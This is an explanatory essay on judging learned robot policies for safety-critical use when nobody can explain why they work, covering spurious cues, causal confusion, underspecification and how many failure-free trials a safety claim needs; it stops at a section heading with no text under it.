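# Judging learned robot policies in safety-critical use when nobody can say why they work

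## What a learned robot policy is and how engineers usually come to trust a machine

A robot policy is the function that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. For decades, engineers wrote that function themselves. For example, they gave a welding arm a list of positions to visit and a rule that stopped it when someone opened the gate. A learned policy gets its behaviour from training, on recorded examples or by trial and error, and nobody writes the resulting rules. Learned policies now fold laundry, make espresso, assemble boxes and tidy homes that were not in their training data.

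Robots that run on AI have also begun factory work, in some cases behind a barrier. Agility, an Oregon company, has humanoid robots working inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Mint published in July 2026. The story contrasts older industrial robots, which follow fixed rules and produce constant results, with humanoids, which operate on statistical likelihoods. An expert panel at the International Organization for Standardization is studying what happens when a humanoid loses its balance and expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

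Someone has to justify removing the safety cage between a robot and the people around it. For a conventional machine, an engineer explains why it is safe and then tests that explanation. A learned policy can pass every test its makers devise even though they can't explain why it is safe. How far anyone should trust it near people then depends on what evidence other than an explanation can support, which depends on how the policy was produced.

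### From images to movements

At each moment the policy receives an observation, which consists of images from one or more cameras, often a written instruction, and usually readings of the robot's joints. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the policy as π(A | o), the probability of the movements A given the observation o. Many policies can therefore produce different movements from the same observation. A usually stands for a chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and the robot carries out some or all of it before the policy supplies a new one. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that the more of the chunk the robot carries out, the older the images behind its last movements. If a hand enters the workspace just after the cameras capture an image, the policy cannot react until its next update, although a simpler controller underneath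 may still correct the arm's motion. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout.

Imitation learning has produced the most convincing results in robot manipulation so far, according to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026). People perform the task, often by steering the robot remotely, while a recorder stores the robot's observations and actions. The basic method, behaviour cloning, then trains a network to reproduce the demonstrated actions. In its probabilistic form, training makes those actions as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a. The formula has no term for the demonstrator's reasons. If a person pauses because a colleague is reaching across, the recording contains the image and the pause, but not the reason for it. The network can lower its training error by using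 any image feature that reliably accompanies pauses, even if that feature is unrelated to the colleague.

Recordings also cover only the situations the demonstrators encountered. A policy that makes a small error, such as a slightly crooked grasp, enters situations that none of them encountered, and its next error may be larger. Gao and colleagues therefore stress that a low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success in a rollout, and developers have to run the robot to find out. Disagreement among demonstrators causes a different problem. If half of them grip a cup by the handle and half by the rim, a network that minimises squared error aims for the average, where there may be nothing to grip. Newer methods avoid this by starting from random noise and refining it, step by step, into one plausible movement, but this makes the robot's behaviour vary more from run to run.

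Reinforcement learning trains a policy with a score instead of examples. Designers write a reward function, the robot tries things in simulation or on hardware, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. HIL-SERL, a system that Gao and colleagues describe, combined 20 to 30 demonstrations with reinforcement learning and human corrections, and reached 100% average success, compared with 49.7% for an imitation baseline. To write a reward function, designers have to write down what they want, which they don't have to do when they collect demonstrations. But the reward covers only what it measures. A program can compute the distance to a cup from position readings, but it needs other evidence to tell whether the cup is clean, and a reward that lacks this evidence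 doesn't train the policy to prefer clean cups. The reward also doesn't determine how the policy earns it.

Many of the most capable learned policies are vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which are large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) divides a typical VLA into three parts. A visual encoder turns the images into tokens, lists of numbers that the rest of the network can process. A vision-language backbone combines these with the tokens of the instruction. An action head then decodes the backbone's output into movements. OpenVLA, an open model from 2024, outputs one movement at a time as seven numbers, six for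 how the end of the arm should shift and turn and one for the gripper. Another model, π₀, refines random noise into a whole sequence of movements in ten steps.

According to Kadam and Parsa, most recent VLAs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. π₀ has 3.3 billion, was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data, and computes a chunk of actions in 73 milliseconds on a single desktop graphics card. An engineer can inspect every parameter and still not know why the robot let go of a cup.

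### Why the tests resemble the training

The training distribution is the range of situations the training data came from, including how often each occurs. Developers normally test a policy on new cases from that same range. This is a good way to check whether the network has just memorised its examples, which is the ordinary worry in machine learning. It is also practical, because rollouts on real robots take time and supervision and cause wear, and the bench where people recorded the demonstrations is already available.

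LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, shows how close test and training tasks can be. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) explains that the usual test keeps the instruction, scene, objects and success condition of the training task and changes only the starting positions, by small amounts. *HINT-WAM* (2026), a careful example, held back 393 of its 3,921 recorded demonstrations of 90 tasks to measure prediction error, then ran 50 new episodes of each task. To check for memorised placements, it also tested an early version of the policy, which succeeded 78.88% of the time on the fixed test placements and 80.94% of the time on 1,800 random ones, and found no sign of memorisation. The paper states that its result measures how the policy copes with new starting positions in familiar tasks, not with unfamiliar tasks.

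A result of this kind holds in service as long as the robot meets the same situations at about the same rates. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) argues that deployment requires more, because scenes change before and during a task and first attempts fail. Any difference between the situations in service and those in training and testing is a distribution shift. Agia warns that a change too slight for the robot's operators to notice can take a policy outside the region where its training data support reliable behaviour.

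### How a conventional machine earns trust

How much this matters depends on what harm a failure can cause. Knight's *Safety Critical Systems* defines a system as safety-critical if its failure could result in loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. IEEE's *Safety Critical* adds that such systems must meet special requirements for development, verification and the evidence developers produce before deployment. The label applies to a use more than to a piece of software. A network that sorts parts behind a locked fence, where its worst error is a broken tray, may become safety-critical when someone removes the fence.

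For safety-critical uses, engineers begin with the hazards, which are the ways the machine could hurt someone. They derive requirements from the hazards, a specification from the requirements, and a design from the specification, and then they build the design. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, explain that engineers must show that the specification captures what people need from the system (intent), that the implementation meets the specification (correctness), and that nothing else in the implementation can do unacceptable harm (innocuity). Showing these things means giving reasons that another engineer can examine. Tests alone are not enough, and aviation does not rely on them alone for confidence in an aircraft.

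Suppose a conventional robot arm stands behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when a hand breaks one of them. The arm could crush a hand, so the requirement is that it stops before a hand can reach it. If a hand moves at 2 metres a second and the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the hand covers 0.6 metres in that time, so the engineer mounts the curtain at least 0.6 metres away. The design explains why the machine meets the requirement, and the engineer uses tests to check the stopping time. If the arm takes 0.4 seconds, the engineer knows what is wrong and that the distance must increase to 0.8 metres. If the stopping time is as expected, a modest number of measurements supports a conclusion about every hand that breaks a beam at 2 metres a second or slower, with or without a glove. The engineer also knows what could make that conclusion wrong, such as worn brakes.

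Explanations of conventional machines can be wrong. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (Shaw, 2026) retells a case from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson about a computer-controlled chemical reactor. If a fault occurred, the computer was supposed to leave all controlled variables as they were. The system engineers meant temperature and pressure, but the programmers thought the phrase meant the valve settings. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the catalyst valve, so the valve stayed open and the reactor overheated. The program followed the rule as the programmers understood it, and it would have passed a test based on their reading. But the mistake was in a written sentence, where a reviewer could have found it. Shaw adds that designers often don't record their reasons at all, so the reasons survive only as oral history within a project. The difference between conventional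 machines and learned policies is therefore one of degree, though it is large.

ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, assumes a complete specification against which engineers can verify each refinement of the design. Engineers often turn to learning because they cannot write such a specification. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian. A training set cannot replace the specification, because it covers a finite list of cases, while a specification can cover infinitely many. The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) identifies rare events as the greatest difficulty, since developers often treat the requirements as implicit in the data, which may contain hardly any safety incidents. Developers can still write concrete safety requirements for the learned component, as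 the guidance expects, but they lack a design that explains why the component meets them.

Engineers have long worked with parts that fail at random. They usually know how a valve fails and which conditions make failure more likely, so they can tell when an old failure rate no longer applies. For a learned policy, they have a failure rate but lack that knowledge. Randomness alone therefore does not account for the difficulty, although Shaw cites the safety engineer Philip Koopman's argument that machine learning breaks the usual development process because it is probabilistic rather than rigorous.

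### A tray-loading arm, and three meanings of "knowing why"

The example used from here on is invented. A factory wants an arm to load trays of parts into a machine while a worker stands beside it. Operators demonstrated the job on a training bench, and the maker trained a policy on the recordings. The policy has succeeded in all 200 trials on that bench. In service it will run 1,000 cycles a day, five times as many as in all its trials. The use is safety-critical because the arm could strike the worker or trap a hand against the machine. Nobody can say what in the camera images leads the policy to slow down, wait or let go.

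People who ask why the arm works may want any of three different things.

They may want a design rationale, which is a checkable explanation of why the arm acts as it does and why that behavior should keep working. The distance calculation for the light curtain is one example. Shaw holds that the reasons for a system's structure matter much more than the structure itself when judging whether the system fits its purpose.

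They may want a description of the mechanism inside the network, meaning which activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input) lead to which movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) works towards such a description by changing the instruction while keeping the scene the same, and connecting the policy's behaviour to its internal representations. As the title suggests, a network can hold information that does not govern what the robot does. Even a correct description of the mechanism can fall short of a rationale. For example, an engineer might find that the arm opens its gripper when a certain group of activations rises, but still not know whether that group will rise at the right moment under new lamps.

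Or they may want a stated reason, which is text that the model produces alongside its action, such as "waiting because a hand is near the slot". Some VLAs write such text before they move, and it can improve their performance. Kadam and Parsa report that one such model, ECoT, raised OpenVLA's success rate by 28 percentage points without additional robot data. Better performance does not make the text a true account of what caused the movement. In some systems, one network writes a subtask and a second network carries it out, so the text does help cause the movement. But the second network also receives the camera images and may respond to those instead.

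The rationale matters most to the worker beside the arm, because only the rationale gives grounds for expecting the arm to behave well in untested situations. A description of the mechanism can help build a rationale, and a stated reason can suggest what to test.

### The assessor's task

The assessor is the person who must judge whether the arm may go into service. Before counting tests, someone must define what counts as a failure, because the count means little without that definition.

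1. State the claim. "The arm loads trays reliably" and "the arm does not injure the worker" are different claims, and each needs a tolerable failure rate and stated operating conditions: the places, tasks, speeds, people and weather for which it should hold.
2. Count the tests, and work out what 200 successes can support at 1,000 cycles a day.
3. Find what the policy relies on, by changing one feature of the scene at a time and by examining the network and any reasons it states.
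4. Search for failures that ordinary trials would be unlikely to meet, and prove limits on the arm's behaviour where the mathematics allows it.
5. Limit the harm, so that an error by the policy does not become an injury.
6. Watch the arm in service, where the lighting, the trays and the people will change.
7. Write the argument, known as a safety case, that connects the evidence to the claim and that someone else can attack.

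## Why success in tests does not show why a policy succeeds

Suppose every operator who demonstrated the tray-loading job wore a blue glove. Training could then have produced a policy that waits when a hand is near the slot, or one that waits when something blue is near the slot. The two policies behave identically on the bench, and each scores 200 out of 200. In the factory, the worker might reach in with a bare hand in one cycle out of a hundred, which is ten times a day. Only the policy that responds to hands would then wait. The glove is a spurious cue, a feature that accompanied the right action in the training data without being the reason for it.

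The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many different policies fit the same training data about equally well.
2. Tests drawn from similar data cannot tell these policies apart.
3. Some of these policies behave differently from one another where service differs from training.
4. So a pass does not show which of these policies the maker has.

Bayes' rule shows what the 200 successes add. It gives the odds that the arm responds to hands rather than to blue, after the trials:

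P(hand | passes) / P(blue | passes) = [P(passes | hand) / P(passes | blue)] × [P(hand) / P(blue)]

Both policies were certain to pass, so the ratio of their chances of passing, shown in square brackets, is 1, and the odds after the trials equal the odds before them. Another 200,000 trials with gloved hands would not change the odds either, so this problem is separate from how many trials are needed to show a low failure rate. The trials are still useful because they rule out all the policies that fail on the bench.

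The arm will not necessarily fail, because the difference between the two policies never matters if everyone in the factory always wears blue gloves. A single trial with a bare hand could reveal the difference, but nobody has a list of the cues to test. IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe* quotes Koopman on a car that developers train to avoid pedestrians, using people in orange safety shirts. The car may learn to recognise arms and legs, or it may learn to recognise orange shirts, and Koopman says there is no end to the features it could be learning. The article also mentions a network at Google that could identify dumbbells only in images that included an arm.

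This worry predates today's robots. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, quotes two early versions of it. In 1996, Whitby thought neural networks posed much harder safety problems than older AI programs built on search and written knowledge. Engineers could test a network on a number of cases and know that it worked, but they would "not in the typical case ever be able to know exactly how". In the preface to a 2000 book, Fox and Das wanted designers to ask whether their systems work and also "do they work for good reasons?" They had in mind ordinary software too, much of which they considered ad hoc.

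Whitby was concerned with the mechanism inside the network, while Fox and Das asked for a rationale. Experiments in two later papers, from 2019 and 2020, showed why ordinary tests do not establish the reasons for a policy's success.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two hypothetical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a lamp that lights when the driver brakes. The second receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. The first learns to brake when the lamp is on, while the second learns to brake for pedestrians. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second, which has less information, drives well on the road. The paper gives no measurements for this illustration.

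An invented example shows how a useless policy can score highly. A camera records ten images a second for a minute, during which the driver makes one three-second stop, so the driver is braking in 30 of the 600 images. If the brake lamp in the images lags the pedal by one image, a policy that copies the lamp is wrong twice, in the image where braking starts and in the image just after it ends. It agrees with the driver in the other 598 images, or 99.7%. When the policy drives the car, nobody else presses the pedal, so the lamp stays off until the policy brakes. But the policy does not brake until the lamp comes on, so the car never stops.

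The paper calls this causal misidentification, although most later work calls it causal confusion. It occurs when a policy learns to imitate an expert by relying on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it. Driving data contain many such signals, because what the driver did a moment ago affects both what the camera records and what the driver does now.

Causal mathematics distinguishes two quantities. Recordings show p(A | X), the probability that the expert takes action A when situation X happens to occur. After a distribution shift, the relevant quantity is p(A | do(X)), the probability of A if someone set X by hand. In the recordings, p(brake | lamp on) is close to 1, but if an experimenter switched the lamp on while the road was clear, the driver would not brake. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, if a learner matches the expert under every such intervention,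 its actions must have the same causes as the expert's.

De Haan and colleagues then measured the effect in simulation. They used three Atari games, a one-legged robot called Hopper, and MountainCar, in which a car has to climb a hill. For each task, they trained two networks of identical design on the same demonstrations, but also gave one of them the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a number on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on demonstrations that the researchers had held back from training. With more demonstrations, the networks without the previous action approached the expert's score. The networks with it needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network with the previous action had a lower error on the held-back demonstrations than the other network, but scored lower when it played.

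The researchers also found that statistics on the MountainCar recordings could not reliably pick out the real causes of the expert's action. They measured mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Two real causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits with the expert's action. The irrelevant previous action shared 0.654 bits, so it looked more like a cause than one of the real ones did. Once the researchers took the preceding situation and action into account, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the three was a cause.

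The researchers trained a network that could ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and kept the subset that earned the most reward. In MountainCar and Hopper, running the policies this way identified the real causes within tens of attempts. The method works only when the inputs divide into meaningful parts, and the researchers had validated it only in simple simulations.

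For a more realistic case, the paper reproduces results from Wang and colleagues, who trained two networks of the same design to drive in the near-photorealistic streets of a video game. One of the networks also received a record of the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With position history | Without position history |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-back data (perplexity, lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
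| Distance (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with the better test score drove worse on every measure. De Haan and colleagues consider this strong evidence of causal confusion in realistic driving. The result fits that explanation, but the number of collisions varied widely, and the figures do not show which cue caused the worse driving.

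In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested planners on nuScenes, a widely used collection of drives recorded on real roads. Each planner had to predict the path that the human driver took next. One small network had no camera input, only the car's own motion and a driving command, and its paths were off by 0.35 metres on average. VAD and UniAD, two elaborate systems that used cameras as well as the car's own motion, were off by 0.37 and 0.46 metres. When the researchers gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect objects, but its planned paths hardly got worse. Changing the speed reading altered those paths a lot. The cars in nuScenes drive straight ahead 73.9% of the time, so carrying on as before is usually the right answer.

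Li and colleagues also measured how often a planned path ran into the edge of the road, which the usual scores had left out. This happened 2.93% of the time for the network without cameras and 1.59% of the time for UniAD. The result qualifies the second premise, because it shows that tests on familiar data can separate some policies that an older score had ranked as equals, if they measure the right thing.

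### Does running the policy solve the problem?

The brake-light policy would fail its first road test, whereas the tray-loading arm has already passed 200 tests in which it actually moved. Such tests expose reliance on cues that depend on the policy's own actions, because the policy now has to produce those actions itself. They don't show whether the arm relies on the operator's glove, because the operator wore it in every test.

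Driving research shows both the value and the limits of running the policy. *DriveE2E* (2025) compared planners' errors on recorded data with their performance in simulated drives, where the policy's actions affect what happens next. The two were somewhat related. A planner called AD-MLP had the largest error on recorded data and drove worst, but VAD had the smallest error while UniAD drove best, succeeding in 47% of drives. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the drop in performance when systems that do well on recorded data have to drive to causal confusion.

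Simulated drives can also reward shortcuts. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes earlier work on driving models that were given target points marking the route and learned to steer by following them. Some of the gains that researchers had credited to better network designs came from this shortcut. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it remains unclear whether driving systems with language models do better because they reason causally or because they use new shortcuts through language, and the standard driving scores cannot distinguish the two.

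### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong policy. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any network trained on those images could reduce its errors by using them. If this were the only problem, networks trained in the same way should all have the same defect.

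*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that test results often don't reveal why a model succeeds. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The data then give no reason to prefer a model with good habits to one with bad habits, so an arbitrary choice during training determines which one is returned.

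An epidemic model illustrates the idea. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 4 and a β of 0.35 with a D of 10 both give a growth rate of 0.25 a day, so they fit the early weeks equally well. But under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 15% if D is 4 and about 36% if D is 10. In the paper's own example, two forecasts fitted the same early data, but their peaks differed by orders of magnitude.

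The researchers found the same thing in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the network's starting parameters. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

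Training on much more data can make a typical model more robust without removing the ambiguity. The researchers tried 30 copies of a larger classifier that had first trained on roughly 300 million images. These did much better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%. But on images with altered contrast, their scores had a standard deviation of 1.9 points, again far more than the 0.1 points on ordinary images. Robot policies that start from web-scale training can likewise fail when testers change a familiar scene.

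Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed only in the random values used at the start of their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A clinic with that camera could not tell from the standard results how accurate its copy would be on its own images, and an assessor of a robot policy is in a similar position.

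D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result on altered inputs describes one trained model, not the design or the training method. If the arm's maker retrains the policy, evidence about what the old policy relied on may not apply to the new one. The paper also gives some grounds for optimism, because if good and bad models score equally well, a maker can insist on a good one without losing accuracy. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed the time of day from the inputs of a model that predicts kidney injury, so that it could not rely on hospital routines. The model predicted just as well on the ordinary test.

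These experiments used classifiers and forecasts, but a recent study found a similar pattern on a real robot arm. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of policy to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Four copies of a small vision-language-action model learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors on held-back demonstrations differed by about 1%, but when each ran ten times on the real arm, they moved it from its resting position in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of those runs.

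The type of policy with the lowest error in the study succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts, and in nearly all the failures the arm never moved. Held-back demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved eventually. Staying still can even improve a policy's score on them, because each recording opened with a short pause in which staying still was correct. After Cowling cut the pauses and retrained the policies, matched versions succeeded in 34 of 70 rollouts, up from 2 of 40.

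The study tested one task on one cheap arm, in dimmer light than in the recordings, and an arm that never starts does not injure anyone. It also found that, in rollouts where the small VLA did start, its error on held-back demonstrations predicted success well. A test score can therefore be informative about the failures in its data but miss the most common failure.

### Drugs without a known mechanism

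Medicine seems to show that people can reasonably trust what they cannot explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. Doctors have also relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, but a series of clinical trials showed that they were wrong. If careful testing is more reliable than theory, rejecting an accurate system because nobody can explain how it works could lead to deaths.

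This is a good argument for testing, but drug trials provide a kind of evidence that the arm's trials do not. In a randomised trial, researchers assign the drug at random, so the patients who receive it do not differ systematically from those who do not. The trial is an intervention, like switching the lamp on by hand, and it can show that the drug causes the improvement even if nobody knows how. In the arm's trials, the hand and the glove always appeared together, so the trials show that the arm succeeds on the bench but cannot show that it waits because of the hand.

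Medical trial results are also hard to extend, because patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial in age, sex or other illnesses, and doctors then have to make judgments that go beyond the evidence. This is one reason regulators approve drugs for particular uses. The equivalent for a robot would be approval for the conditions its tests covered. The example of medicine therefore supports using unexplained systems within tested limits, but much less so outside them.

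Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, makes a related objection in Robohub's *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?* (2017). If an explainable car has a safety incident every 100,000 miles and an unexplainable one every 150,000 miles, then over 30 million miles the explainable car has 300 incidents and the other has 200. Templeton thinks it would be insane for the law to insist on the explainable car.

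If both rates come from the conditions in which the cars will operate, Templeton is right, because service then does not differ from testing and the third premise does not apply. An explanation becomes more valuable when conditions change or when engineers have to repair a fault. Templeton accepts part of this, conceding that engineers could make sure the unexplainable car never repeated a particular error but could not be sure they had eliminated errors very close to it.

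### Drivers whose brains nobody inspects

MIRI describes the human brain as mostly a black box, yet an examiner will license a driver after a short drive, without asking how the driver's brain works. It may seem unfair to ask more of a robot.

The examiner can rely on a short test because people know so much about one another. Nobody needs to test whether a candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a green coat, because candidates have spent years among other people and know what a collision would do to a person. Examiners also know how drivers tend to fail, for example when they are tired, drunk or distracted. In terms of Bayes' rule, the odds heavily favour the good reason even before the test. An assessor has no comparable knowledge of a new network, and Templeton expects self-driving cars to fail differently from human drivers.

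This reply may weaken with time. If thousands of robot arms ran similar policies for years, assessors would learn how such policies tend to fail, and a short test of a new one would be stronger evidence. But the results on random seeds suggest caution about how far that experience would carry over to a newly trained policy.

### The open world and false rationales

In *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), Nolte, Salem and colleagues argue that people blame learning for too much. Safety is hard to establish for any automated vehicle, however it is designed, because developers cannot foresee every situation it will meet in an open world. In their example, a vehicle approaches a row of parked cars as a pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. If the specification never mentions areas that the sensors cannot see into, a planner with handwritten rules is as dangerous as a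 learned one. Fox made a similar point in 1993 about mathematical proofs of software, which are only as good as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use.

A rationale does not protect anyone from a hazard that nobody imagined. But Nolte and colleagues also identify problems specific to learned components. Engineers cannot examine the inner workings of a network as they would an ordinary design, small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output, and it is hard to show that a dataset covers enough.

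These problems are worse in the open world, where conditions can change in ways nobody anticipated. If a worker trips and falls towards the arm faster than the approach speed the light curtain was designed for, the engineer knows which assumption failed. Nobody can list the assumptions behind the tray-loading policy, so the factory manager does not know whether to report changes such as new lamps, different trays or workers with bare hands.

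A rationale can also be plausible and false. The engineers in Shaw's example had an explanation of why their chemical reactor was safe, and the surgeons who performed radical mastectomies had a rationale for the operation. A convincing explanation may make things worse if testers believe it and stop looking for problems. Anyone who demands a rationale should therefore demand tests as well.

But a false rationale is often easier to expose than a hidden cue, because it leads to predictions that can be tested. If the maker says that the arm waits because it detects a hand, then the arm should wait for a bare hand, a gloved hand and a hand holding a rag, and it should ignore an empty glove. A few trials could refute the claim. The arm's 200 successes alone do not imply how it would respond to a bare hand or an empty glove.

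### What a rationale adds

A rationale gives an assessor a reason to expect a result to hold in untested conditions. A policy can still be safe without one. For example, an arm that waits for blue gloves is safe beside a worker who always wears them, even if nobody knows why it waits. Having a rationale also does not guarantee safety, since it can be false or leave out a hazard.

Without a rationale, the assessor has less reason to expect the policy to work in the factory. There may still be some reason, for example if the maker's earlier policies worked with new lamps and bare hands. But the 200 successes themselves support a claim about gloved hands on the training bench. To extend that claim to the factory, the assessor needs trials under factory conditions or direct evidence of what makes the arm wait.

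## Calculating how much testing a safety claim needs

Factory trials would fix one defect of the bench trials, because the worker would sometimes reach in with a bare hand. The assessor would then have to decide how many trials are enough. The basic calculation uses only the number of trials and the number of failures, so it works even for a policy that nobody can explain. But the result depends heavily on the claim, so the assessor has to state the claim first.

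### Stating the claim

A testable claim includes a specific failure, a tolerable rate, the operating conditions and the software version. For example, the claim could be that when the arm runs version 1 of the policy and loads the listed trays at up to half a metre a second, beside one trained worker and under the hall's usual lamps, it strikes the worker or traps a hand in at most one cycle in a million. At 1,000 cycles a day, that allows one event every 1,000 days on average. A company running 100 of these arms could have one every ten days, so it might want a lower rate.

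Task success is a poor guide to this kind of failure. One rollout in *RoboLab*, a collection of simulated tests for general-purpose policies (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), counted as a success even though the robot dropped a milk jug short of the bin and put an orange in by mistake.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveyed 113 papers on learned policies for robot hands. Of these, 98 stated a criterion for success, and no two criteria were the same. One paper required the hand to hold an object 10 centimetres above the table for 20 seconds, while another accepted half a second in simulation. A third measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal, so the policy's own prediction affected its score.

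The safety claim has to name the version of the policy it covers, because the results on random seeds suggest that trial results for one trained policy may not hold for a retrained one.

### What a clean record supports

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, that a program handles any given input either correctly or incorrectly, and that the randomness comes from the surroundings that supply the inputs. For the arm, the failure rate p is the share of cycles in which it would strike or trap the worker, with each kind of cycle weighted by how often the factory produces it. A policy that builds its movements from random noise adds further randomness.

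If p stays constant and the cycles are independent of one another, the probability of n cycles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest rate they cannot rule out is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so the bound is

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For the arm's 200 clean trials, the bound is 1.5%, a rate that would mean 15 failures a day. The arm may be much better than that, but the trials cannot show it. An arm that fails once in 10,000 cycles would pass all 200 trials 98% of the time, and one that fails once in a million would pass them 99.98% of the time, so a clean record hardly distinguishes the two.

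Supporting a claim of one failure in a million cycles takes about 3 million cycles without a failure. One arm would need just over eight years to run them, and ten arms would need about ten months. One failure along the way raises the total to 4.7 million cycles, and two raise it to 6.3 million. These larger totals assume that nobody changes the policy after a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reports that when a nuclear protection system fails, engineers typically take it offline, fix it and begin a new sequence of tests.

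Running millions of cycles beside a person would also expose that person to the danger the tests are supposed to rule out. The maker could use a dummy hand instead, but would need evidence that the policy responds to a dummy hand as it would to a real one.

### How much robot laboratories test

Robotics labs usually run far fewer trials, mostly because they want to know which policy works better. In Abuelsamen's survey, 89 of the 113 papers reported experiments on real robots, and 19 of those never gave the number of trials. Among papers that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common was 10. With 20 trials each, two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are statistically indistinguishable.

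The Toyota Research Institute set a higher standard in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025). The team ran about 1,800 rollouts on real robots, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. In simulation, it ran 200 for each combination. The evaluators did not know which policy they were watching, the order was random, and an image overlay helped them put objects in the same starting positions for every policy. The team warns of a significant risk that many robotics papers are "measuring statistical noise". It also notes that its own intervals describe particular trained policies and do not account for randomness in training.

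The same study shows that a count of failures depends on how accurately people record them. A second group of reviewers checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and found a discrepancy of 2.31% in the success rate. An error of that size hardly matters when researchers compare policies that succeed about half the time, as the Toyota team intended. But it is larger than the 1.5% failure rate that 200 trials without a failure cannot rule out, so an assessor who sees no failures in the records should ask how many the observers missed.

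*RL-100* (2025) describes a system that learns from a small set of human demonstrations and then improves by reinforcement learning on real robots. The system succeeded in all 1,000 trials across eight tasks, including folding towels and pouring, and ran in a shopping mall for more than seven hours without failure. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the trials were divided evenly, each task had only 125, and the bound for a single task is 2.4%. By the same calculation, seven hours without failure can't rule out an average of one failure every 2 hours and 20 minutes.

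| Clean trials | Where the number comes from | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at 1,000 cycles a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Most common count in Abuelsamen's survey | 26% | 259 a day |
| 50 | Real rollouts per condition by the TRI LBM Team | 5.8% | 58 a day |
| 200 | The tray-loading arm | 1.5% | 15 a day |
| 1,000 | *RL-100* | 0.3% | 3 a day |
| 3 million | A claim of one in a million | 0.0001% | 1 in 1,000 days |

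Abuelsamen recommends about 100 real rollouts for each reported success rate, because the margin of error is then at most about ten percentage points. A policy that succeeds in 50 of 100 rollouts probably has a true success rate between 40% and 60%. This margin is narrow enough to decide whether a research idea works, but far too wide to support a claim about injuries.

### Can cleverer tests shorten the count?

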